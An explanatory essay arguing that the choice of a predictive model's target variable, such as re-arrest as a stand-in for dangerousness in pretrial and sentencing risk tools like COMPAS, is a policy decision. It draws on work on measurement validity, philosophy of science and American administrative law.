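# Choosing what a predictive model optimises as a policy decision

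## How a goal becomes a target variable

A predictive model is a formula or computer program that estimates an unknown outcome from known facts. Banks use predictive models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, hospitals use them to pick patients for extra care, and many courts in the United States consult them before deciding whether to hold a person in jail until trial. Each model estimates a recorded outcome, called its target variable. Someone had to choose that outcome, usually because what the institution cares about, such as whether a person is dangerous, is not recorded.

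One view is that the choice of target variable is a technical detail best left to the people who build the model. The opposing view is that it is a policy decision, because it determines how benefits and burdens fall on a whole class of people and evidence alone cannot settle it. Judging between these views requires some understanding of what the choice involves and where it fits among the other steps in building a model.

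### Learning from labelled cases

Most of these models come out of supervised learning. A developer collects past cases whose outcome is already on file. For each case the file holds some features, which are facts such as age or the number of earlier arrests, and a label, which is the value that the target variable took in that case: 1 if the person was "rearrested within two years", for example, and 0 if not. A fitting procedure then searches a family of formulas for the one whose outputs come closest to the labels. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a textbook of machine learning, write the quantity that the procedure tries to make small as

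$$R_S[f] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}(f(x_i),\, y_i)$$

Here *n* is the number of past cases, *x* is the features of a case, *y* is its label, *f(x)* is the model's output, and the loss is a penalty for the mismatch between output and label. The hope is that a formula that does well on old cases will also do well on new ones. No term in the expression represents what the institution wanted to know, so if *y* records arrests, the procedure finds the formula that best matches arrests.

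### Constructs and their stand-ins

In the social sciences, a construct is something that one wants to know about but cannot observe directly, such as dangerousness, medical need or quality. Researchers operationalise a construct by defining it in terms of something they can record, and the recorded outcome is called a proxy. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) urged computer scientists to adopt these terms, and they use socioeconomic status as one of their examples. Status cannot be measured directly, so a researcher may use income as a proxy, but this would understate the status of an artist who has a large fortune and small earnings.

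Income then needs a measuring rule, which can give a wrong result even when every entry is correct. The British benefits system Universal Credit added up a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month window. Human Rights Watch, whose findings Jacobs and Wallach cite, reported that pay of £1,000 arriving on 30 March and again on 29 April could therefore look like a monthly wage of £2,000. Even loan default needs a rule. Hardt and Recht point to a Federal Reserve dataset that counts a person as having failed to perform if, within a set period, they fell 90 days behind on at least one account or acquired a public-record item or a new collection-agency account.

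Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree, and the case for it rests on argument as well as numbers. Income as a measure of status would probably reflect the known link between low status and poor health, but with exceptions, such as wealthy college students, who often have low incomes but good access to medical care.

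Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, imagine an employer who wants a model to find "good" sales employees. Good might mean personable, but that is hard to define and harder to measure. Sales figures are easy to monitor, so the employer makes sales the model's target and defines a good employee as the one with the highest predicted sales. This makes a salesperson who trains newcomers, or who talks customers out of purchases they would regret, a worse candidate, though nobody decided that those things do not matter.

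The employer could have chosen other targets, but each would miss the goal in a different way. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness and machine learning, note that performance reviews carry the biases of the managers who write them. Closed sales depend partly on customers' prejudices and on whether the workplace is hostile to some of its staff, although they look more objective than reviews. Hardt and Recht imagine a company that can perfectly forecast how many hours each applicant will work over the next five years, and that hires on that basis. The rule marks down anyone likely to take the parental leave the company offers. Because the forecast is perfect, the problem comes entirely from the choice of what to forecast.

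A goal often goes through several proxies before it becomes a target variable. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* draws on six months that one of its authors spent inside the data science team of an American e-commerce and media company. A subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and it hoped to improve the "quality" of these leads. The staff agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance. That made dealers' past decisions the natural target, but few dealers shared them. The team turned to credit scores instead, and then to whether a score was above 500, a threshold suggested by market analysis and word of mouth. This made anyone with a lower score a bad lead, even someone a dealer might well have financed. The model never worked well enough to use and the company halted the project, but by then the definition of quality had changed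 considerably, mostly because of which data the company had.

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, found similar habits when they interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care. The interviewees started from the data they had and swapped one candidate target for another when the first proved impractical. Several set a fixed minimum for predictive accuracy but accepted some loss of validity. One company and fifteen interviews show that people can choose a target because it is predictable and convenient, without anyone asking which candidate comes closest to the goal, but they cannot show how common this is.

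### A county's wish and a column of data

Suppose a county wants to release people before trial unless they are dangerous or will flee. That goal is clear enough, but to train a model the county needs to label each past defendant with a one or a zero, and it must make several separate decisions to turn the goal into those labels.

- **The event.** Danger might become a new arrest, a new charge or a new conviction. Since no record of all crimes exists, tools of this kind usually settle on arrest. Flight usually becomes failure to appear in court, which court records show directly. But as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe, one person misses a hearing to avoid prosecution and another because an employer would not give time off, so even a perfectly recorded event can differ from the construct. The county must also decide whether danger and flight share a column or get one each.
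- **The offences.** Any arrest might count, or only arrests for felonies, or only those for violence.
- **The period.** The county might watch for the event until the trial ends, or for a fixed time such as two years.
- **The threshold.** The finished model gives each person a score, and someone has to say above which score the county treats a person differently.

The documentation for COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool that many American jurisdictions use, defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years" (quoted in Jacobs and Wallach). This definition specifies the event, the offences and the period. Choosing the threshold is a different kind of decision, because it comes after the model and doesn't change any labels. The threshold determines how many false alarms the county accepts to avoid a miss.

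Three invented defendants show how much hangs on the wording. The county released all three, and each went to trial after six months.

| What happened | Any misdemeanour or felony arrest within two years | Arrest for violence before trial | Any arrest or missed court date before trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested for shoplifting after fourteen months | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrested for assault after three months | 1 | 1 | 1 |
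| Missed one hearing, never arrested again | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The facts are the same in all three columns, and each column is a plausible interpretation of the county's goal. But only a model fitted to the left-hand column will treat people who resemble the shoplifter as risks.

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) uses pretrial release as a running example. It points out that defendants in jail have no label because they have no opportunity to be rearrested, so developers typically train on the people whom judges released. It also notes that, before using any data, the county has to settle its overall goal and the options open to the judge, which might include text-message reminders or money for transport as well as release, bail and detention.

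### Target, features and model

People easily confuse the target with two other choices, the features and the type of model. The features are the information about a person that the model uses. The type of model is the form of the formula, which might be a short points scale that a judge can add up by hand or something far more opaque. Mitchell and colleagues treat all three as distinct decisions, each with consequences for fairness. If the county removed home address from the features, or replaced an opaque model with a points scale, every entry in the table above would stay the same.

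Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that a biased definition of the target is guaranteed to bias the predictions relative to the construct, while bias in a feature need not. If a feature is recorded so badly that it is of little use for predicting the label, the fitting procedure can give it little weight. The procedure cannot discount a bad label in the same way, because its only standard of success is how closely the predictions match the labels.

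The choice of target does, however, affect which features a model should use. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that when the target is a proxy, it can be a mistake to follow the common rule of giving a model every available feature because useless ones do no harm. Suppose two people have identical arrest records, one of them lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, and neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour. The person under heavier policing probably committed fewer offences to build up the same record, and so is less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood as a feature therefore improves the prediction of arrests but worsens the prediction of offences.

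Their result is exact for models that are linear in the extra feature. If, among people who are alike in all the other features, the extra feature correlates with the proxy and the construct in opposite directions, a model without it predicts the construct at least as well as one with it, and in general better. A developer can compute the correlation with the proxy from the data, but normally has to assume the sign of the correlation with the construct, because nobody has recorded the construct.

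The same authors tried this on a synthetic version of real patient health records, which gave them a more direct measure of need to check against. They trained two models to predict future medical costs. One used 150 predictors, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic facts. They counted how many of the patients each model would enrol in a care programme had at least three chronic conditions the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size.

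### Why more data does not repair a poor target

Extra columns can make matters worse, and extra rows reduce only random error. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this kind of error with a ruler. Single measurements of a person's height come out a little high or a little low, but if the ruler has no bias, the average of many measurements converges on the true height. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, so averaging a million profiles would give a very precise estimate of the height people claim rather than their true height.

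The general point fits on one line. For people with features *x*,

$$E[\text{proxy} \mid x] = E[\text{construct} \mid x] + E[\text{proxy} - \text{construct} \mid x]$$

where *E* stands for the average over all such people. A model trained on the proxy estimates the left-hand side, and more cases bring the estimate closer to it. The last term is the average proxy error, and the number of cases appears nowhere in it. If that error is the same for everybody, all the scores shift together and the ranking of people survives. If it varies with the features, some kinds of people get scores that are too high relative to others, and they go on getting them however large the sample. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, work this out for linear regression: when the measurement error correlates with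 the features, the estimates are biased and do not converge on the right values.

Hardt and Recht write that "a poor target variable cannot be ironed out with additional data," and more data can even take a model further from the construct. Suppose the employer has two equally able groups of salespeople, one in a rich district where each sells 100 cars a year and one in a poor district where each sells 60, and the model uses district as a feature. Trained on a few dozen patchy records, the model might predict sales of 93 and 71. Trained on a million records, it will predict 100 and 60. The second pair is a better forecast of sales but a worse measure of ability, because the noise in the small sample happened to hide part of a difference that has nothing to do with ability.

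The usual tests will not reveal the problem either, because developers run them on cases held back from training, and those cases normally have labels from the same source. Passi and Barocas note that the resulting figures measure how well the model predicts the label, not the true outcome. In the employer's case, the reported accuracy would rise as the records accumulated.

A different kind of information can help. Mikhaeil and colleagues consider a survey that records who has been diagnosed with diabetes, not who has the disease. People without health insurance are less likely to have their illness diagnosed. The survey could not supply the information needed to correct for this, so the researchers used public health research on diabetes prevalence to model how disease turns into diagnosis. Their predictions were more accurate than those from a regression on diagnoses alone. Zanger-Tishler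 and colleagues suggest instead obtaining the true outcome for a small subset of people and checking the model against it. For the county, either approach would mean finding out how often an offence in each neighbourhood leads to an arrest, which cannot be learned from more arrest records.

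## The argument that choosing a target is making policy

If the county found out how often an offence in each neighbourhood leads to an arrest, it could correct its labels. Someone would still have to decide which offences are serious enough to justify jail before trial, and how long to watch for them. In *Procurement as Policy*, an article on how American public agencies buy machine-learning systems, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue that whoever makes these decisions is making policy.

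They argue that agencies that want to predict recidivism, or a return to crime, use re-arrest as a proxy. Risk is one of many things that "cannot be truly observed", they write, so "the proxies we select to measure them reflect policy choices". Eaglin (2017) had reached a similar view two years earlier in *Constructing Recidivism Risk*, by studying the tools that courts consult at sentencing. Eaglin argues that developers often decide which events count as a new crime, and over what period, without guidance from law or policymakers.

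Neither article sets the argument out step by step, but it seems to need four premises.

1. Nobody can observe the construct directly, so a recorded outcome must stand in for it.
2. More than one recorded outcome is a tenable stand-in, and evidence alone does not settle which is best.
3. The candidates rank people differently, so the choice between them changes who bears the burdens.
4. A public body that makes a choice of this kind for all the cases it handles is making policy.

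Validity studies, which compare a measure with other signs of the construct, might sometimes rule out all but one candidate. If they leave several, the other three premises still need checking, although the argument does not need all of them.

### What it means that nobody can observe risk

A person's risk of offending is a probability, which no record can show. If someone with a 30 per cent chance of offending does offend, the file will show only the offence. Weather forecasters can still test their probabilities by checking whether it rained on about 30 per cent of the days to which they gave that figure. The county cannot reliably do the same for crime, because nobody reliably records offences, and whether one is recorded depends partly on where it happens.

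"Cannot" is also a little strong, since a county could pay to learn the true outcome for a small group of people. It doesn't have the true outcome for everyone in its files, partly because of cost. The University of Cincinnati researchers who built Ohio's risk assessment tools collected data on several outcomes, including convictions, probation violations and breaches of institutional rules. Eaglin reports that they settled on arrest for a new crime largely because following cases to a later stage would have required a longer study. Someone also has to make the budget decision of how much to spend on a better label.

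The conclusion doesn't really depend on this premise, though. Hours worked are easy to observe, but the company that used a perfect forecast of them to hire still gave lower scores to people likely to take parental leave. The county can count missed court dates, but it must still decide whether preventing them is worth jailing people.

Choosing a target therefore means deciding what to care about and which record to accept as a sign of it. Only the second decision arises because the construct cannot be observed directly. A county with a perfect record of every crime would not need a proxy for crime, but it would still have to choose which crimes its model should predict.

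### Whether the choice changes who goes to jail

The argument works only if different targets put people in different orders. If the order were always the same, the county would jail the same people whichever target it picked, provided it had the same number of places. Here are four invented defendants, with the scores that two accurate models might give them.

| Defendant | Chance of any arrest within two years | Chance of arrest for violence before trial |
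|---|---|---|
| Many arrests for shoplifting | 60% | 2% |
| Several arrests for drug possession | 55% | 3% |
| One old conviction for assault | 25% | 9% |
| First arrest, accused of attacking a partner | 20% | 12% |

If the county has room to hold two of them, it would jail the shoplifter and the drug user if it used the model that predicts any arrest, and the other two if it used the model that predicts violent arrest. Both models could predict their targets perfectly.

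Real lists would probably overlap more than this, since a long record tends to raise a person's score on many targets at once. To measure the overlap, the county can fit one model to each candidate target, fill the same number of places from each list, and count the people who appear on only one. The county could reasonably leave the choice to its developers if two people in a thousand appear on only one list and they have nothing in common, but not if two hundred do and most of them live in the same few neighbourhoods. Whether the third premise holds therefore depends on the tool and the population, so somebody should check it each time.

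Who bears the burden also depends on what happens to people with high scores. Eaglin notes that a score at sentencing may influence whether someone gets prison or probation, the length of a prison term, and the conditions of probation. If the county used the same ranking to hand out bus fares and text-message reminders, a high score would be an advantage. Developers do not always know how their tools will be used. Indiana courts use a tool derived from Ohio's at sentencing, though according to Eaglin, nothing in its documentation indicates that its developers designed it specifically for that purpose.

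### When a choice counts as policy

The last premise can look like just a definition of "policy" as a choice that settles a whole class of cases and that evidence does not settle. By that definition, choosing a target is policy, but so is choosing which side of the road people drive on, and neither side burdens anyone more than the other. The choice of target matters because different targets burden people differently, so the argument also needs the premise about rankings.

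The definition of a target can determine who goes to prison even if its developers had no policy in mind, which seems to be true in many cases. The Ohio researchers wanted to finish their study in reasonable time, though they also noted that arrest has some connection with public safety. The developers of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a tool built on Canadian data, preferred criminal charges to convictions because they thought charges involved less measurement error. These are sensible research reasons, but they don't lessen the harm to a person who receives a longer sentence because of the definition.

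Eaglin's comparison with sentencing law is the best support for the premise. American lawyers have argued for decades about whether a judge may lengthen a sentence because of conduct that never led to a conviction. The Constitution permits it, and states allow it to varying degrees. The United States Sentencing Commission decided that the federal guidelines would take such conduct into account. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, defended that decision in print, and the legal scholar Kevin Reitz attacked it in print. Everyone involved treated the issue as one of sentencing policy.

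A developer who chooses arrest as a tool's target decides a closely related question without any such debate. The training data count a person as a repeat offender if the police arrested him, even if prosecutors declined to bring a charge or a court later cleared him. The guidelines deal with what the defendant himself may have done, whereas the target deals with arrests of other people, whose records affect his score. If anything, this makes the target harder to defend, because a defendant can dispute an allegation about himself but has little chance of disputing an arrest in someone else's file. How much weight to give an unproven accusation seems to be a policy question whether a commission or a developer decides it.

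None of this implies that elected officials must choose the target themselves. Legislatures hand policy decisions to expert bodies all the time.

### Can the scientist just report a probability?

A natural objection is that developers estimate probabilities and officials decide what to do about them. On this view, values enter when a judge decides how much risk is too much, and they play no part in the model. Philosophers of science debated a similar division of labour in the 1950s.

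In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists must make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses, because no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain. A scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Statisticians face the same decision when they pick a significance level. At the 5 per cent level, they accept a one in twenty chance of finding an effect when there is none, and the data cannot determine whether that is the right level. Philosophers now use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

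Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and let other people act on those probabilities. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A physician may want it for children and a veterinarian for pet monkeys, and no single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" can suit them both.

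To illustrate his proposal with invented numbers, suppose tests make it 99 per cent likely that the batch is safe, and count the benefit of using a safe batch as 1. If the veterinarian puts the harm of live virus to a monkey at 50, the expected value of using the batch is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49, so the veterinarian should use it. If the physician puts the harm to a child at 1,000, the expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01, so the physician should not. The scientist gave both the same 99 per cent and did not need to know what either was planning.

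Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 99 per cent means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 99 per cent, which raises the same problem. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities, but he conceded that this was a serious difficulty for his view. He also admitted that his view did not look much like ordinary science, since textbooks on electrodynamics give Maxwell's equations without a probability.

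Later philosophers have mostly tried to repair or extend Rudner's argument. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was flawed but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, used research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant, to argue that the consequences of error matter well before scientists announce a result, including when they choose a method or classify their data. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, applied this reasoning to machine learning, arguing that people who design a recidivism model must make trade-offs that reflect values and that in some cases affect different groups differently.

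The labels in the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide illustrate Douglas's point. Some of the people in its data were in institutions, where a violent act might never lead to a criminal charge. According to Eaglin, research assistants therefore judged whether each incident would have led to a charge had it happened outside. An assistant who counts doubtful incidents will label more people as violent recidivists than one who leaves them out, and the model's probabilities incorporate those judgments.

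Even if everything Jeffrey said is right, the objection would fail for a simpler reason. His physician and veterinarian disagree about what to do, but both want to know whether the batch contains live virus. In the county's case, people disagree about which outcome to estimate the probability of.

Suppose a judge wants to know the chance that a defendant will commit a violent offence within two years, and the tool reports the chance of any arrest in that time. Write *V* for the violent offence, *A* for the arrest, and *x* for what the tool knows about the defendant. Then

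$$P(V \mid x) = P(V \mid A, x)\,P(A \mid x) + P(V \mid \text{not } A, x)\,\bigl(1 - P(A \mid x)\bigr)$$

The tool supplies only *P(A | x)*, the probability of arrest. Suppose two defendants each score 40 per cent. Among people like the first, 50 per cent of those arrested and 10 per cent of those not arrested have committed a violent offence, so the chance of violence is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 26 per cent. Among people like the second, the figures are 5 per cent and 2 per cent, so the chance of violence is about 3 per cent. The judge cannot tell these defendants apart from their scores, however carefully he or she weighs the harm of violence against the harm of jail.

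Jeffrey's defenders could suggest that the developer report several probabilities, such as one for any arrest and another for violent arrest, and let the judge use whichever fits. This would be an improvement, but the list could include only outcomes that somebody records, and someone would still have to choose which of those to include. More importantly, leaving the choice of target to the judge, who is responsible for the decision, makes sense if the choice is a matter of policy but would be odd if it were a technical detail.

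The same goes for people who want to keep values out of risk estimation. They usually want values to enter openly when someone frames the decision, and choosing a target is part of that framing. Rudner described opponents who held that choosing which problem to study involves values but comes before the science begins. Someone with that view should be willing to say that choosing a target is not the modeller's job.

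Rudner also discussed the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's distinction between questions that arise within a language, such as whether there are any black swans, and the question of which language to use. Carnap considered the choice of language practical, and Rudner compared it to choosing between a Democratic and a Republican administration. Choosing a target variable works in much the same way. Once the county has settled on "any arrest within two years", a defendant's probability of arrest is a factual matter on which a modeller can be right or wrong, but whether to predict arrests or violence is a practical question. Even Jeffrey noted that his own proposal might contain a hidden practical decision of this sort, because Carnap's method for calculating probabilities required someone to choose a particular function, and Carnap regarded that choice as practical too.

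### If this is policy, is everything policy?

Developers make hundreds of choices. If every choice that affects someone's score is policy, the word is no longer useful, and no agency could ever finish a model. This is a fair objection to raise with Mulligan and Bamberger, because they count as policy the type of model, its training data, and the screens and rules through which staff receive its results, as well as the target variable.

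One of Mulligan and Bamberger's examples concerns food stamps, the federal programme that helps poor households buy groceries. In 2002 the Department of Agriculture barred several shops serving mainly Muslim East African communities from accepting them, after a computer system flagged their sales as possible fraud. The suspicious signs included large purchases a few minutes apart and totals in round dollars. A reporter, Florangela Davila, found ordinary explanations. Women in these communities often shopped in twos and threes, and families without a car bought a lot at once, sometimes a whole goat for $150. Many customers ordered meat by the dollar rather than by the pound, so their totals were round. Mulligan and Bamberger conclude that whether to use one model of normal shopping for everyone or separate models for different groups is a policy decision. The case is persuasive, but it does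 not concern the choice of target, and it makes the need for a limit more pressing.

Mulligan and Bamberger look for the limit in American administrative law. Federal agencies may not make substantive decisions arbitrarily, and must be able to show that they considered the relevant facts and had reasons. Agencies also do much internal housekeeping that requires no such record. Courts have therefore long had to distinguish the two, and Mulligan and Bamberger take two tests from the courts' rulings.

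**Does the choice limit what officials can decide later?** In *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974), a federal appeals court considered two sets of guidelines that the Parole Board had issued without public consultation. One listed nine categories of factors for officials to consider, with thirty-two subcategories. The other was a table that gave the range of months a prisoner would have to serve, based on six levels of offence severity and four bands of a "salient factor score". The Board said that both were only general statements of policy or internal procedure. The court disagreed, because calculating the score was purely mechanical and the table left a narrow range of months. The list of factors contained no formula, but it would still focus officials' attention on what the Board had approved, to the exclusion of other factors. The court found that the criteria "have significant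 consequences", without suggesting that they were unfair.

**Does the choice add specifics that the general standard does not dictate?** In *Hoctor v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1996), a regulation required owners of dangerous animals to keep them behind appropriate fences, and an internal memorandum later required those fences to be eight feet high. Eight feet may well be a sensible height, but it cannot be derived from the word "appropriate". Judge Richard Posner held that the department could not adopt the number so informally. He reasoned that the more specific a rule is, the harder it is to claim that the general standard already implied it.

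Together these tests exclude many design choices and systems. A model's programming language neither restricts a judge nor gives content to any legal standard, and the same is usually true of a system that monitors an agency's computers for intruders or tracks its supplies. Mulligan and Bamberger also exclude choices that a statute or scientific knowledge directly requires. The developer would have no policy to make if a legislature wrote the target into law, or if validity studies showed that only one target was tenable.

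The choice of target fits the *Hoctor* test well. A law requires judges to consider danger to the community, and a developer defines that danger as arrest within two years. The two-year period is much like the eight feet in *Hoctor*, because one year or three would be just as compatible with the law.

Whether the choice meets the *Pickus* test is less clear, because many risk scores are only advisory. A judge who thinks a score is too high can release the defendant anyway. Yet the Board's list of factors contained no formula either, and the court still thought it would shape decisions. Some places also require judges to explain on the record why they departed from a recommendation, and a judge who releases someone against the tool's recommendation may be blamed if that person commits a crime. Judges can give a score less weight, or none, but they cannot turn a prediction of any arrest into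 a prediction of violence. How far the target limits judges depends on how closely they follow the tool, so a tool that every judge ignored would hardly set policy.

Mulligan and Bamberger apply the tests mostly to other choices, such as the cut-offs between low, medium and high risk and the measure of fairness, but they include what a system optimises among the questions on which an agency should give reasons. The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority, would disagree, since it has described its own predictive modelling as "internal enforcement policy" that needs no public comment. The federal statute behind these cases does not govern county courts, so for most bail and sentencing tools the tests can help people think about the line, but no one could enforce them.

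### The targets in judges' heads

Some people accept that a target involves values and think this counts in favour of using models. A judge who detains a defendant as "dangerous" must have some idea of what the danger is. That idea may rest on a missed hearing, an insolent manner or the memory of another defendant who went on to kill someone. Nobody can look it up, and the judge may not be fully aware of it. A model's target is written down, and anyone with the data can replace it with another and see whose scores change. In *Using Algorithms to Address Trade-Offs Inherent in Predicting Recidivism*, a study of a matched sample of 67,784 Black and White people under federal supervision, Skeem and Lowenkamp make the related argument that fairness trade-offs are inherent in predicting recidivism, whether a human or an algorithm does it.

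This seems right. Eaglin could compare how several tools define recidivism because their developers had written the definitions down, and nobody could do the same for several judges. Written definitions are also easier to criticise than unwritten habits. But this is an argument for preferring models to judges, and it gives no reason to think that choosing the target is a technical decision rather than a policy one.

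When a county moves from its judges' separate judgments to a shared score with a written target, it also adopts a general policy, which it may not have had before. Twenty judges with different ideas of danger will make different mistakes, so a defendant who does badly before one might do better before another. When all twenty consult the same tool, the same definition of danger is part of every case. Mulligan and Bamberger point out that American courts draw a similar distinction when they review law enforcement. Courts largely cannot review an agency's decision not to pursue one offender, but they do review a general policy about which offenders to pursue, because it affects a broad class of people.

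A model's target may be stated in its documentation but unclear to the people who use its predictions. A judge may see only the words "high risk of recidivism", which sound like a statement about crime, while the definition in terms of arrests is in a technical manual. Even experts in court can struggle to find out how a tool works. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant challenged his sentence because the judge had consulted COMPAS. The case reached the state's highest court, but no court was able to establish how the tool used gender. That question concerned a feature rather than the target, which COMPAS's documentation does state, but the case shows how little a court may learn about a tool it relies on.

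Models can also be compared with written guidelines, not only with judges' private intuitions. Legislatures and commissions have often tried to guide sentencing by listing what judges should and should not consider. The federal guidelines once ruled out nearly every personal characteristic that might predict violence, apart from criminal history, and a defence lawyer could read them and object. Eaglin argues that the value judgments in risk assessment tools are harder to identify than those in earlier attempts to bring prediction into sentencing. A model's value judgments may well be easier to see than a judge's but harder to see than a guideline's.

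Developers who define the outcome do not always explain why they chose it. Eaglin found explanations for the choice of outcome in the Ohio tools and the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, but none from Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS. Without an explanation, a critic can see that the target is arrest but cannot tell whether anyone considered an alternative.

### When a private firm makes the choice

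The fourth premise is limited to public bodies, so it does not apply to a firm that builds a model for its own business. The company that defined a good car-loan lead as someone with a credit score above 500 decided a whole class of cases, and people below that score may have lost a chance to buy a car. But it was not exercising public power. It had to obey lending and discrimination laws, and beyond that it could choose its target much as it chose its prices, without explaining itself to the people affected.

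A firm that sells its model to a court cannot jail anyone, and its definition of recidivism has no force until a public body adopts the tool. The definition then becomes part of how the state treats people, whether or not any official has read it, so the public body is making policy when it buys the tool.

In practice, officials often have not read a model's documentation, and there may be none to read. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent public-records requests about six algorithmic programs to forty-two agencies in twenty-three states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied its algorithm and details of how it was developed. Most had no record even of what problem the model was supposed to address or how anyone would measure its success. An agency without such a record is very unlikely to have compared one target with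 another.

A firm also has its own reasons for preferring some targets. Eaglin argues that developers want data that are cheap, varied and easy to obtain, which can lead them to choose definitions that conflict with a state's sentencing policy. A firm that sells one product in many places also has reason to keep a single definition, even though two states may disagree about whether a minor arrest should count against someone. The firm's choice then becomes policy in both states, and the people it affects can do little to challenge it because public contracting rules generally allow only losing bidders to object.

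Bringing the work in-house would remove the commercial motive, but an agency can still leave its reasons unstated. Pennsylvania's own sentencing commission developed the state's sentencing tool, and Eaglin found no explanation for choosing re-arrest as the target in that case either.

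## Whether evidence can show which target is right

The argument that choosing a target is making policy depends on evidence leaving the choice open. If studies could show that one recorded outcome was the best stand-in for danger, a county could leave the choice to researchers. Social scientists have well-developed tests of construct validity, and the county can learn a good deal from them.

### Eight tests of a measure

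Jacobs and Wallach combine methods from political science, education and psychology into a set of tests. They begin with reliability, which means a measure gives similar results at different times if what it measures has not changed. One of their examples, from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, is Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so the score must have reflected something else.

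A reliable measure can still be wrong, so the other seven tests concern validity. Here is how they apply to a county that wants to know people's risk of reoffending and has chosen "any arrest within two years" as its target.

| Kind of validity | The question | Applied to risk of reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | People with long records should mostly score higher than people with none. |
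| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrests leave out crimes that lead to no arrest, and include arrests of innocent people. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | Scores should resemble those of a tool that researchers have already shown to track offending. |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other construct? | Two people who offend equally should not score differently because police patrol one of their streets more. |
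| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that played no part in building it? | People with high scores should admit to more offences in a confidential survey. |
| Hypothesis | Does it bear out what researchers believe about the construct? | Scores should fall as people grow older, because offending does. |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | The county should ask whom it jails because of the scores, and whether it can defend that. |

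Some of these tests are so easy to pass that they can't separate one target from another. Arrests, charges and convictions are probably all rarer among older people and more common among people with long records, so all three would look plausible and fit what criminologists expect. Agreement between tools can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS scores would probably correlate with those of other tools that use arrests, which would hide the error the tools share.

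The more demanding tests use a record that the model never saw. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues tested a model that picked patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost. They compared its scores with the patients' actual health and found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Cost understated the needs of people with poor access to care, who run up smaller bills when they are ill. A county would need a similarly independent record of who offends, which is much harder to get than a medical history.

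Content validity raises another problem, because people may understand a construct differently. Jacobs and Wallach regard most of their examples as relatively uncontested, and name patient benefit as the possible exception. That seems right for recidivism if it just means committing another crime, but less so for "danger to the community", which a judge may have to assess. Two people who disagree about whether selling drugs makes someone dangerous disagree about what the construct means, and no correlation can resolve that disagreement.

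### The California review of COMPAS

In December 2007 Jennifer Skeem and Jennifer Eno Louden reviewed the evidence on COMPAS for California's prison department. COMPAS is meant to measure a person's risk of recidivism and "criminogenic needs", problems that make further crime more likely and that treatment or supervision might address. Skeem and Eno Louden expected a sound measure of needs to relate coherently to other such measures and to register changes in a person's risk over time. According to Mulligan and Bamberger, the reviewers concluded that COMPAS reliably assessed "something that looks like criminogenic needs and recidivism risk", but found "little evidence" that it actually assessed those things.

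COMPAS may have measured the right thing, but nobody had shown that it did. The reviewers also doubted whether the results would apply in California. The formulas came from a sample of probationers in New York, while the department mainly wanted to assess prisoners and parolees. The California data left out eight groups of inmates who might have had greater needs, including those with mental health classifications. Much of the information came from the offenders themselves, with no safeguard against exaggerating or playing down their problems.

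Mulligan and Bamberger say the review recommended that California reject the tool. The state kept using it. The California State Auditor's *Report 2010-124 Recommendation 1 Responses* records that the parole division wrote a COMPAS assessment into its operations manual in August 2016.

Later studies were more favourable to COMPAS. *Evaluating the Predictive Validity of the Compas Risk and Needs Assessment System* (Brennan, Dieterich and Ehret, 2009) found that most of the tool's scales had acceptable internal consistency and predictive validity, though Brennan had co-founded the company that made it. *Evidence-Based Risk Assessment in a Mental Health Court* (Picard, 2016) found that COMPAS predicted re-arrest well among offenders with serious mental illness, although it was better at identifying low-risk people than at distinguishing medium risk from high.

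These results matter because a tool that could not predict re-arrest would be useless, but they address only part of the review's complaint. A study like Picard's shows that people with high scores are more likely to be re-arrested. But for Jacobs and Wallach, predictive validity requires the scores to predict something that was not built into the measure, and COMPAS already defines recidivism as arrest.

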